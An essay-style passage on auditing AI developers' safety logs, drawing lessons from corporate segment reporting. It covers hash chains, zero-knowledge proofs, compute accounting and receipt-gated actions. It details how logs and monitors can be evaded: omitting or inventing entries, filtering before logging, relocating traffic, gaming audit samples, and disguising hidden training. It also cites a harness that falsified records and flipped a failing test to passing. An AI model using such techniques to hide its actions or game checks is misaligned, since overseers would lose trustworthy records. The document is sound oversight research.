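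Researchers need more detailed records than a company's published report to see which businesses it merged into one segment. In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) used confidential US Census Bureau data on individual plants. They grouped each company's plants by industry and checked whether the company reported each group as its own segment or merged it into a larger one. Companies were more likely to merge a group when separate figures would have helped competitors or exposed conflicts between managers and shareholders. The researchers found no evidence that companies reporting only one segment merged groups to hide such conflicts.

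Cheng and Wang examined what companies disclose about their segments after defining them. They studied American companies with several segments from 2000 to 2020 and looked for 17 items that SFAS 131 covers, such as assets and capital expenditure. On average, companies left out an item about half the time, even after the researchers excluded items that a company didn't have. Companies omitted total assets 20.5% of the time and capital expenditure 30.7% of the time.

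Many of these omissions were probably legal. Apart from revenue and profit, a company has to disclose an item only if the chief operating decision maker regularly reviews or receives it. If the management approach worked perfectly, the omitted items would be ones managers didn't need, and investors would have little use for them either.

Cheng and Wang tested this with share prices. They matched each company with a portfolio of single-business companies in the same industries, and measured how quickly its share price caught up with news that had already moved the portfolio. Among companies that omitted the most items, prices lagged so much that a trading strategy based on the delay earned about 1.06% a month. They found no significant delay from omissions at companies with able managers, strong governance or little to fear from competitors. The management approach therefore seems to work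 where managers know what to look at and have little reason to hide it.

### Sony, PACCAR and Archer-Daniels-Midland

Sony's accounts in the early 1990s show how a broad segment could conceal losses under the old standard. Sony had bought CBS Records and then, in 1989, Columbia Pictures. It reported two segments, electronics and entertainment, and the entertainment segment combined a profitable music business with a film business that was losing a lot of money. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Sony Corporation and Sumio Sano* (1998), Sony's outside auditors and its own American finance officers preferred to report music and films separately, but Sony kept them together.

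By March 1994 Sony's film business had accumulated net losses of about $967 million. Sony's annual report for that year discussed its share of the box office and its Academy Award nominations, but didn't disclose the film business's net loss of $448 million. In November 1994 Sony wrote off about $2.7 billion of the value it had recorded when it bought the studios, and its shares fell by more than 5% in Tokyo.

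The SEC found that combining the two businesses "had the effect of obscuring" the losses. The violations it found concerned the misleading picture in Sony's press releases and in management's discussion of results in its annual filings. It didn't rule that the entertainment segment itself broke SFAS 14. Sony settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to a $1 million penalty in a related court case. It also agreed to adopt SFAS 131, which would require it to report the film business separately.

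The management approach gives the SEC a more direct test, which is to compare a company's published segments with its internal reports. In 2013 the SEC charged the truck maker PACCAR with failing to report its parts business separately from its truck sales, even though its executives reviewed the two separately. PACCAR settled without admitting or denying the charges.

A company can also shift profit between its segments without redefining them. In 2026 the SEC charged the agricultural company Archer-Daniels-Midland, alleging that sales between its segments had inflated the profits of its Nutrition segment. A $10 million discount on a sale between segments raises the buyer's profit by $10 million and lowers the seller's by the same amount. The company's total doesn't change, so reconciling the segments to that total won't reveal the discount. To find it, an auditor has to compare the internal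 prices with those that outside customers pay.

### What Larry Page was shown

PACCAR's executives saw figures that its investors didn't. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the issue was which figures one particular executive received. In 2017 SEC staff asked why YouTube wasn't a segment. Alphabet (2017) replied in August that its chief operating decision maker was Larry Page, then its chief executive, and that he received operating results for Google as a whole. Google, including YouTube, was therefore one operating segment. Alphabet's other businesses, such as Waymo, were too small to report separately and appeared together as "Other Bets".

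The SEC asked for more detail, and in a second letter in December, Alphabet (2017) described who received which reports. Every quarter, Page received revenue figures for each of Google's product areas, but no profits or expenses for any of them. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google and reported to Page, received reports with operating results for each product area, including YouTube, but Page didn't receive those reports.

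This difference mattered because, as EY explains, a business is generally not an operating segment if the chief operating decision maker sees only its revenue, which isn't enough to judge its performance. YouTube's profit was in Pichai's quarterly report but not in Page's, so Alphabet could leave it out of the accounts. If Alphabet had added one column to Page's report, its single Google segment would have been much harder to defend.

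Page did see some of these figures once, in January 2017, when he previewed the planned operating results by product area that the board received. Alphabet argued that this didn't count as regular review because it happened once a year, after he had approved Google's plan. Alphabet also had to explain why YouTube's head, Susan Wojcicki, had the title of chief executive if YouTube wasn't a separate business. It replied that she reported to Pichai, as other product leaders did, and that the title made no difference.

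The letters show who received which reports, but not why Alphabet arranged them that way. An innocent explanation is plausible. Alphabet had reorganised in 2015 so that Google could have its own chief executive, and Page may not have wanted to manage YouTube as well. But a company that wanted to keep a unit's profit private could arrange its reports in the same way.

The SEC eventually got more information through a different rule. In October 2019, its staff wrote that YouTube, mobile search and desktop search had different growth rates and margins, and asked Alphabet to discuss them separately under the rule on management's discussion of results (SEC, 2019). That rule depends on what investors need to understand the results, not on what Page received. Alphabet agreed in December 2019 to disclose YouTube's advertising revenue (Dave, 2020, *Google parent Alphabet shared YouTube revenue after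 U.S. SEC request*).

Alphabet still didn't disclose YouTube's profit to investors. Its results for the second quarter of 2020 gave operating results only for Google, which made $7.6 billion, and Other Bets, which lost $1.1 billion (Alphabet, 2020). Alphabet has since made Google Cloud a separate segment, but its *FAQs and General Information* still places YouTube in a segment called Google Services, along with Search, Android and Maps.

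Pichai is now Alphabet's chief executive and chief operating decision maker, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. He received YouTube's operating results in 2017, and Alphabet's segments now depend on the reports he receives. If he still receives YouTube's results, that wouldn't automatically make YouTube a segment, because SEC staff also consider how he uses the information. EY lists other evidence they may examine, including budgets, the organisation chart and the targets that determine executives' bonuses. It would be harder for a company to run a business for years without a budget or anyone responsible for its results than to change a column in a report.

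### Could AI developers disclose the logs they already use?

A similar rule for AI would require developers to disclose the safety records that their leaders already use. It would have some of the same advantages. Developers wouldn't have to build a second log for outsiders, and auditors could check the published figures against internal dashboards and the minutes of safety meetings. Auditors would also learn what each company's leaders considered important enough to watch.

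But developers could shape their internal reports, as companies can with segments. Suppose a lab handles 900,000 requests a day through a general assistant and 100,000 through a companion app. The assistant produces 1 harmful output per 10,000 requests, and the app produces 20. If the lab's chief executive sees only the combined rate, the lab would publish 2.9 per 10,000, and nobody outside would learn of the app's higher rate. An auditor could ask, as SEC staff do, whether anyone has a budget or a target for the app alone.

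Segment reporting also has a safeguard that safety logs lack. A company's segment figures must reconcile to a total that auditors have checked separately, but nobody has an independent total of harmful outputs. Billing or computing records might show how many requests a developer handled, but not how many produced harmful outputs.

Managers and AI developers also have different incentives. A manager who doesn't know which of her businesses loses money will probably suffer for it eventually, so she has a reason to collect the figures even if she would rather not publish them. But a developer can sell a popular product for a long time without counting its near misses. A rule that covered only what leaders reviewed would also have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used, because the leaders handling the first response didn't know about it.

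ASC 280 partly addresses this problem by requiring some figures regardless of how managers run the company. These include revenue from each group of similar products, revenue from abroad, and revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total. If a company reorganises its segments, it must recast earlier figures to match, unless this is impracticable. An AI rule could likewise combine internal logs with a short list of events that every developer must count. It could also require a developer that changes its units to recount the previous period. The lab with the companion app would then have to publish a rate for each product, regardless of which figures its chief executive reviews.

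## Can signed logs and cryptographic proofs close the gap?

A rule requiring developers to disclose the safety logs their leaders already use would achieve little if the developers could edit those logs first. Engineers have good tools against editing, but these protect only what somebody recorded. For example, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to the names of the people who approved its release.

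### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its *hash*, which works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes even a comma in the file, the hash changes. In a *hash chain*, the software combines each new entry with the hash of the entry before it:

new hash = hash(previous hash + new entry)

Suppose the March log of 212 safety events is a hash chain and someone deletes entry 57. When the auditor recalculates the chain, neither entry 58 nor any later entry matches the hash stored beside it.

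A developer who alters an entry could also recalculate all the later hashes and hand the auditor a new chain that passes verification. To prevent this, somebody outside the company has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of a recent hash. Entries can also carry a *digital signature*, a code that the signer computes from the entry using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly those words, but not that the words are true.

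A checkpoint can also be public. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reduces each batch of events to a 32-byte value and posts it to a blockchain, where the operator can't change it. In tests it detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm, and posting the values for 100,000 events cost $2.30. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal" because they can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

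### Entries that vanish by accident

A hash chain by itself can't show that entries have been removed from its end. If the March log lost its last twelve entries before anyone outside took a checkpoint, the other 200 would still verify, because every link between them would be intact.

Records can go missing from a log without any dishonesty. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether each action an agent proposes may go ahead, and records the decision in a hash chain. When the database was set to confirm records before saving them to disk, crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions that the system had already sent out, yet every chain still verified. If one of those decisions had allowed a $450 refund, the company would have paid it with no record of who authorised it.

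Saving each record before sending the decision fixed the problem. Shaw then found no decisions missing from the records in 70 runs and 155,946 requests, despite deliberately crashing, freezing and disconnecting parts of the system. But saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. This version also recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent's software, so an auditor can't treat a recorded permission as proof that the action took place.

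*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured losses of up to 31% when several processes wrote to one log. These losses were accidental too, and the same software recorded everything when actions came one at a time. A lock that let only one process write at once eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long, so an engineer might leave it out just to keep the system fast.

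### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that signing can't make up for a missing entry. In the proof's model, the audited party is an agent and the team that runs it. They write their own records and may sign them, and they can leave out actions but not invent them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records.

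The auditor checks a claim that every action of some kind met a fixed policy. She applies a rule to the records, and the result is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls the rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the agent sent two approved emails in March and logged both. In a second scenario, it also sent a third, unapproved email and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the agent's log reads identical entries in both cases, so her rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

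The same reasoning applies to any set of records that only the audited party writes. However good the records look, they are compatible with a history that includes one more violation, so a sound rule can never return "supported". Neither signatures nor an outside checkpoint of the submitted entries helps, because the missing email has no entry to sign or checkpoint. The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the assumption that the audited party can omit an action without leaving a trace elsewhere.

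Zhao's email case shows how a second record can change an auditor's conclusion. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends an email outside the firm. The auditor has logs from the agent, the gateway and a separate server that issues approvals. For one email, the recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so that email met the policy. For another, sent to a press address, the agent logged that a user had clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server had issued no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim of compliance for the whole month. For a third email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage, so the auditor can't tell whether the email met the policy.

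The agent's log is also signed and chained. It passes verification even though it lacks one of the four emails the gateway recorded, because verification shows only that the logged entries are authentic.

Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. The auditor needs only one authenticated violation to refute the claim about March. To support it, she has to match every delivery in the gateway's log to an approval, and she needs good evidence from outside the log that no email could leave by another route.

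### Testing the second writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied working *harnesses*, the programs that run an agent, call tools for it and record what it did. They gave one harness a hash chain and made the harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but every falsification was exposed by a ledger kept outside the harness, which logged the harness's traffic with the model and the processes it started.

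That was their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparing the two records before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered ones. When three people carefully read each record in an earlier set, the majority noticed only 37% of the alterations.

The ledger also exposed a gap that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent, and a clumsy design choice would explain the gap.

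A second writer can accurately record what passes through it and still mislead an auditor about what happened. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. One half of the ledger accurately recorded the model's traffic, including the false result. The change was detectable only because the other half had logged how the test program actually ended.

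Independent records are harder to get. To check that nobody had doctored the ledger, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. This is a good check on a company that uses another company's model. But if the auditor is examining the model's developer, the provider's copies are the developer's own records. The mail gateway in Zhao's case has a similar weakness, because the firm's IT staff run it, so it is independent of the agent's team but not of the firm.

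Records from outside the company would be stronger. In the scheme described in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and publishes it in encrypted form. But a service could still collude with the agent's operator, and an auditor can't tell from valid receipts whether others are missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating agents, would have independent witnesses number the entries on each channel, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only on channels that the witnesses watch, as the paper acknowledges.

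The assumption that the audited party never invents an action looks weakest where a company publishes a rate. A few million invented harmless requests would lower the rate of harmful outputs, and a hash chain would protect the invented entries as well as the real ones. The auditor would have to look for log entries missing from the second record, as well as entries in the second record missing from the log.

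### When the audited party chooses the scope

The proof concerns omissions from a record under a policy that somebody has already set. The result changes if the audited party also decides what the policy covers.

Better evidence makes the verdict on a narrow claim more reliable without widening the claim. In the two versions of March, if the unapproved third email had no attachment, the firm's narrower claim would be true in both. An auditor with the gateway's complete log could then correctly return "supported" even though the log includes the third email. Likewise, an auditor using an independent recorder placed after the invented lab's filter would find that the lab's log was complete.

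Zhao requires the claimant to fix the scope before anyone checks the records, which gives some protection, much as trial registration does. But researchers register a trial before they have results, whereas a firm that writes a claim about March in April already has the March logs and may know which emails would cause trouble. Even a firm that writes the claim in February can draw on what went wrong in January.

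### What newer tools prove

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they certify: that a particular model produced an output, that a developer trained a model on particular data, or that the training had some property, such as protecting privacy.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) shows how a customer could check that a provider used the advertised model rather than a cheaper one. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a value that ties it to one model and one set of hidden instructions without disclosing either. It can then attach a proof to a response. A proof for a small model (0.6 billion parameters) took about 450 seconds to produce on a graphics processor. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens (words or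 parts of words) in every response and still pass the check. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would take about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

Each proof covers a single response, so proofs for 212 responses wouldn't show that there were only 212. They also wouldn't show whether any of the responses was harmful. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general when the right answer depends on an outside source such as human judgement, but becomes possible if the source signs its answers. A developer that wanted to prove its count of harmful outputs without revealing the conversations might therefore need reviewers to sign each judgement, and somebody would have to define "harmful" for them.

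A mathematically sound proof can still be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that knows the auditor's test data before it commits to a model. The provider could design its training data around the test and obtain a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The paper's proposed remedy is to use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so someone other than the provider must supply it.

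*Secure hardware* runs a program in an isolated part of a chip and issues a signed statement of which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests this way, so that the developer's model and the auditor's questions both stay secret. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the hardware is ready, but that Google and Amazon don't offer it through their model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. Song objects that secure hardware also moves trust to the chip's manufacturer. For logging, the hardware could show that the developer ran exactly the program it had promised to run. If that program starts recording after the filter, the signed statement will be accurate, but the log will still omit whatever the filter removed.

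Other researchers have tried to stop companies from behaving well only where the auditor is looking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators ran in its advertising library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators without a thorough clean-up.

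Their solution hides which answers the auditor checks. Suppose she tests whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates, using 200 cases from each. A company that knows these 400 cases can shrink the measured gap between the groups by one percentage point by changing two answers. To prevent this, the company must first answer a larger set, say 2,000 cases split equally between the groups. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers without revealing which. The company now has to change at least ten answers to lower the gap by one point across the whole set, and many more to be confident of passing whichever sample she draws. In experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the manipulation, though the chance stayed very low when one group was small. Hiding the sample also doesn't protect against a larger set that leaves out the most troubling cases. The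 auditor has to agree to the set, but the company may be the one to propose it.

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) assume that a platform will optimise for whatever score the regulator uses. A platform can often present the same harmful video with several captions, and an automatic detector may rate one version as far less harmful than another. In their invented catalogue, one harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in a disguised one. By choosing the lowest-scoring versions, a platform could meet an average limit of 0.10 while showing users only harmful content.

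Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of an item the score of its worst version. Every harmful item in the catalogue then scores at least 0.85, so under a limit of 0.20, harmful content can make up at most about 24% of what users see (0.20 ÷ 0.85), whatever the platform does. In a simulation, it made up 7.4% when the platform pursued its own interests within that limit. The guarantee depends on a published list of which versions count as the same item, and Burnat and Davidson explicitly leave bargaining over that list out of their analysis. If the platform persuaded the regulator to list the disguised version as a separate item, that version's score would go back to 0.15.

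## Where in an AI system should the logging boundary be drawn?

A second writer can record only what reaches it. The mail gateway in Zhao's teaching case recorded an email that was missing from the agent's log, but it would have recorded nothing if the agent had paid a bill or given dangerous advice in a chat window. Somebody therefore has to choose the point between a user's request and its effect in the world at which to start counting events. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats "where to log" as a separate question from what to log and how.

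### One task, six places to count

Suppose an office manager asks the invented lab's agent to pay a caterer's March invoice. Her mailbox contains the real invoice and a forged one with a different bank account. The agent calls the model eight times and uses tools five times, four times to read emails and files and once to pay. The model proposes paying the forger in one of its eight outputs. A filter blocks that output, the model tries again, and the agent pays the caterer.

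The lab's app could record this as part of one *user session*, together with everything else the manager did that afternoon. A task stays inside its session however many steps it takes, so a session count helps an auditor notice splitting. Recording by session also lets her see harm that builds up over several messages. But as Anthropic found, a developer can't always group requests from its customers' software into sessions.

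The *entry point* is the software that admits requests and measures usage for billing. The manager's message is one request there. The entry point handles each request before anyone labels it harmful, harmless or a test, which makes reclassification easier to spot. The record needs only a time, an account and a size, but it doesn't show what the model did. Staff tools that call the model directly may also bypass the entry point.

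The blocked payment to the forger appears in full only in the model's *raw output*, before the filter. This is the only logging point that exposes pre-filtering. It is also the most intrusive, because the record includes text that even the user never saw. Normally, only the lab can write this record.

The next possible boundary is the agent's five *tool calls*. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that the relevant unit for an audit is the action that a policy covers, such as a file operation, a database query or an approval. It also distinguishes an action that the log covers from one that an auditor can reconstruct. An auditor can't fully reconstruct a payment logged without an account number, or an email logged without its recipient. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. It would be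 better for the log to be written by a permission server that another team runs and that has to approve each payment. This would also expose bundling, because the server handles every payment separately.

The *computing hardware* spends a few seconds on the task, probably while serving other customers. A meter can show that the chips were busy, but not whom the agent paid. The *outside system*, here the bank, records one ordinary payment. It would do so whether the lab or a partner ran the model, so its records can reveal activity that the lab has moved to a partner. Those records don't show the blocked attempt, and if the agent uses the manager's login, the bank may not know that an agent was involved.

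| Where to count | Who writes the record | Move it best exposes | What it misses | Storage and privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User session | The lab's app, or a customer's | Splitting | Blocked outputs; requests without a session | Low for a count, high for full conversations |
| Entry point | The lab, or a partner cloud | Reclassification | What the model did; staff tools that bypass it | Low |
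| Raw output | The lab | Pre-filtering | Whether anything happened as a result | High, mainly in privacy |
| Tool call or permission server | The agent's software, or preferably a separate team or the customer | Bundling | Harmful advice; actions by another route | Moderate; the details can be sensitive |
| Computing hardware | The chip's own meter, or an inspector's sensor | Relocation to undeclared jobs on the same machines | The content and purpose of the work | Little private content, but costly equipment |
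| Outside system | The bank, mail host or other recipient | Relocation to a partner | Everything stopped earlier; who was using the account | Little new storage, but many organisations must cooperate |

A public product should have two logging boundaries, one at the raw output for harm done by words and one at the permission server for harm done by actions. An auditor can then check both logs against the total at the entry point, which is easy to count.

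### Matching the safety log to the bill

Suppose the invented lab billed its customers for 1,000,000 requests yesterday. Its safety log contains 6,000,000 entries because the lab counts sub-requests. The auditor groups the entries by request number and finds that they come from only 600,000 requests, so the log has no entries for the other 400,000.

The lab explains that a partner runs 40% of its traffic. The auditor asks for the partner's own usage statement, which lists 370,000 requests. Engineers trace another 20,000 to failures in which the lab billed the customer but the model never answered, leaving 10,000 unexplained.

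If the partner doesn't use the lab's filter, and its traffic is as risky as the rest, its 370,000 requests produced about 185 harmful outputs, three times the 60 in the lab's log. The failed requests are a billing problem. The auditor needs the text of the unexplained 10,000. If she reads a random 1,000 and finds nothing harmful, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, which allows for up to 30 harmful outputs in the whole group. If nobody kept the text, she can't put a useful upper limit on that number.

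An auditor could also use billed tokens to estimate the average size of the missing requests. Suppose the bill covers 1 million requests and 2 billion tokens, and the 600,000 logged requests used 900 million of those tokens, or 1,500 each. The 400,000 missing requests then used 1.1 billion, or 2,750 each. The log lacks 40% of the requests but 55% of the tokens, which suggests that longer tasks, perhaps agents' work, are more likely to go unlogged.

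The auditor should also look for logged requests that don't appear on any bill. Some will come from free users or staff, but any invented requests would also be among them.

As with business segments, the comparison depends on a total that somebody else has checked. Customers have a reason to dispute an inflated bill, and the lab has a reason not to undercharge. But the lab doesn't bill for free use, staff use or training, so the auditor needs another total for those.

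### Matching declared jobs to computing time

Every job uses chips, which are expensive and hard to hide in large numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which an inspector checks an operator's declared jobs and then tests whether they account for nearly all the computing that took place. Miles Brundage and others had already used the term in 2020, and a 2024 definition covered only estimates of how much computing a customer had used. Baker and colleagues added the comparison between the total and its declared uses.

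In one version, the inspector counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares them with this figure:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the job achieves. Suppose 1,000 chips run for a 720-hour month, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each can perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the operator declares 1.08 × 10^24 operations. At 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 600,000 chip-hours and leaves 120,000 unexplained. At about 42%, it accounts for all 720,000. An honest but inefficient operator could therefore appear to be hiding a sixth of its computing, and a dishonest one could blame inefficiency for the gap. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%. Repeated calculations add to the uncertainty. *Mechanisms to Verify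 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recalculated some results to save memory.

Better records would narrow these margins. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers on-chip meters that would count clock cycles or something similar. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for individual jobs, so that an operator could show that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity without revealing what the jobs contained.

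Cloud companies already have a simpler total, the chip-hours they bill to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that auditors add up the jobs run for each customer and compare them with that total. They rate this as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export rules. A developer could still split a training run among several cloud companies. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that inspectors can detect this if they can identify the kind of work running at each one. Counting the machines is also hard. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers.

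### Measuring from outside the chip

Inspectors may not want to rely on meters that the operator can tamper with, so researchers have tested whether a chip's electricity use can reveal what it is doing. Like aerial methane surveys, this produces a record that doesn't depend on the company's estimates.

Total power use is a weak check on hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.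 When the inspector could impose the tightest restrictions, which included rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

The pattern of power use over time is more informative. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The method distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for previously unseen models.

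A meter for a whole data centre is easier to install but gives a less clear signal. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. In tests that used only simulated data-centre recordings, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. Small-scale training runs with the disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

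The closest test of a completeness claim is Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson's system learned the power signature of the work an operator had declared, without needing examples of cheating, and raised an alarm whenever the chip's signature looked different. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

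But the system did need an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the system missed all of the best-disguised training and raised no extra alarms. An operator who controls the reference recording can in effect decide what counts as normal. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly run some training of their own to check that the alarm still works. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector.

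### No record, no permission

All these checks look for missing records afterwards. Web browsers use a different method for certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity. If a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates, gives a criminal one for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Under Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, authorities submit certificates to public logs that allow additions but no deletions, so the bank can search for certificates it never requested.

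A log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate. Chrome requires two timestamps for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for longer ones, from at least two log operators. Chrome blocks the connection if a certificate lacks them, but Chrome's policy doesn't classify issuing such a certificate as misconduct in itself.

This gives the authorities a strong reason to log without anyone having to prove that they hid something. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple’s Update* explains that authorities weren't technically obliged to publish certificates, but browsers could refuse unpublished ones. Chrome began doing so for most certificates in 2018, and Apple followed that October. Medical journals had used similar pressure when they refused to publish unregistered trials. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate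 Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, Chrome's rules have also directly required authorities since June 2026 to log every website certificate before issuing it.

The system took years to mature. Stark and Thompson acknowledged in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020) that Chrome checked the signature on each promise but not whether the log had kept the promise. Chrome began checking that in March 2021 (Ristić, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, 2022). Later, a public log began returning timestamps signed in the name of a test log that browsers don't accept. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) found that 12 of the 35 authorities using the log had issued at least one certificate that broke the browsers' rules. Although the authorities had been careless, browsers could still reject these certificates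 because they checked the timestamps themselves.

An AI agent's permission to act could depend on a record in the same way wherever somebody can refuse the action. A bank could reject an agent's payment unless it came with a receipt from an independent log. A mail gateway could hold an email until it found a matching approval, which Zhao suggests as an improvement to the firm's system in the teaching case. A software distribution site could require a receipt before publishing an agent's package, and a cloud company could require one before starting a large training job. Each receipt should identify the exact action, since a general receipt for "a payment" would also let the agent pay the forger.

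Requiring receipts wouldn't prevent harmful advice, because a chat user who wants dangerous instructions will accept them without a receipt. It also wouldn't stop an agent from acting through an account that looks like a person's, unless the bank required receipts from people too. Somebody also has to decide what happens if the log breaks down. Chrome stops enforcing its logging rule if it can't update its list of logs for 70 days, because otherwise an old browser might reject good certificates. A bank that stopped requiring receipts when the log failed would give attackers a reason to disable the log.

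Certificates are also much easier to publish than conversations. Chromium doesn't let anyone hide the names in publicly trusted certificates, because untrustworthy authorities could use the same option to hide bad certificates. Nobody would want an AI log to publish payments, but it could publish a hash of each one. The public could then check that a record existed, and only an authorised auditor could read it.

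### The case against keeping the text

The strongest objections are to logging the raw output and the details of tool calls. Under European data protection law, organisations should keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A complete record of the office manager's task would include her emails, the caterer's bank details and possibly other people's private messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a log is a high-value target for attackers. The log can also contain trade secrets, such as a customer's unreleased designs, or enough raw output to help a competitor imitate the lab's model.

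Many business customers have therefore negotiated *zero data retention*, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. This conflicts with a safety need. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions, while its existing safeguards for these customers examined each interaction separately.

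Anthropic initially required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). It expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*). By early September it was backing away from the rule after customers complained (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A regulator that required every developer to keep everything would probably meet the same resistance, and the law would support some of the customers.

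When customers use a model through a partner's cloud, the developer may not hold the record. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company processes the data. A rule that covers only logs under the developer's control would miss this use, so the partner needs a matching duty, or at least a duty to supply a count.

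The volume of data is a weaker objection than it first appears. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs about 0.01% as much as running a large model on it. That estimate excludes the cost of reading the data, protecting it, and linking each action to the information that led to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says those links are the most expensive part of a log to record and search.

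### Keeping less, or keeping it sealed

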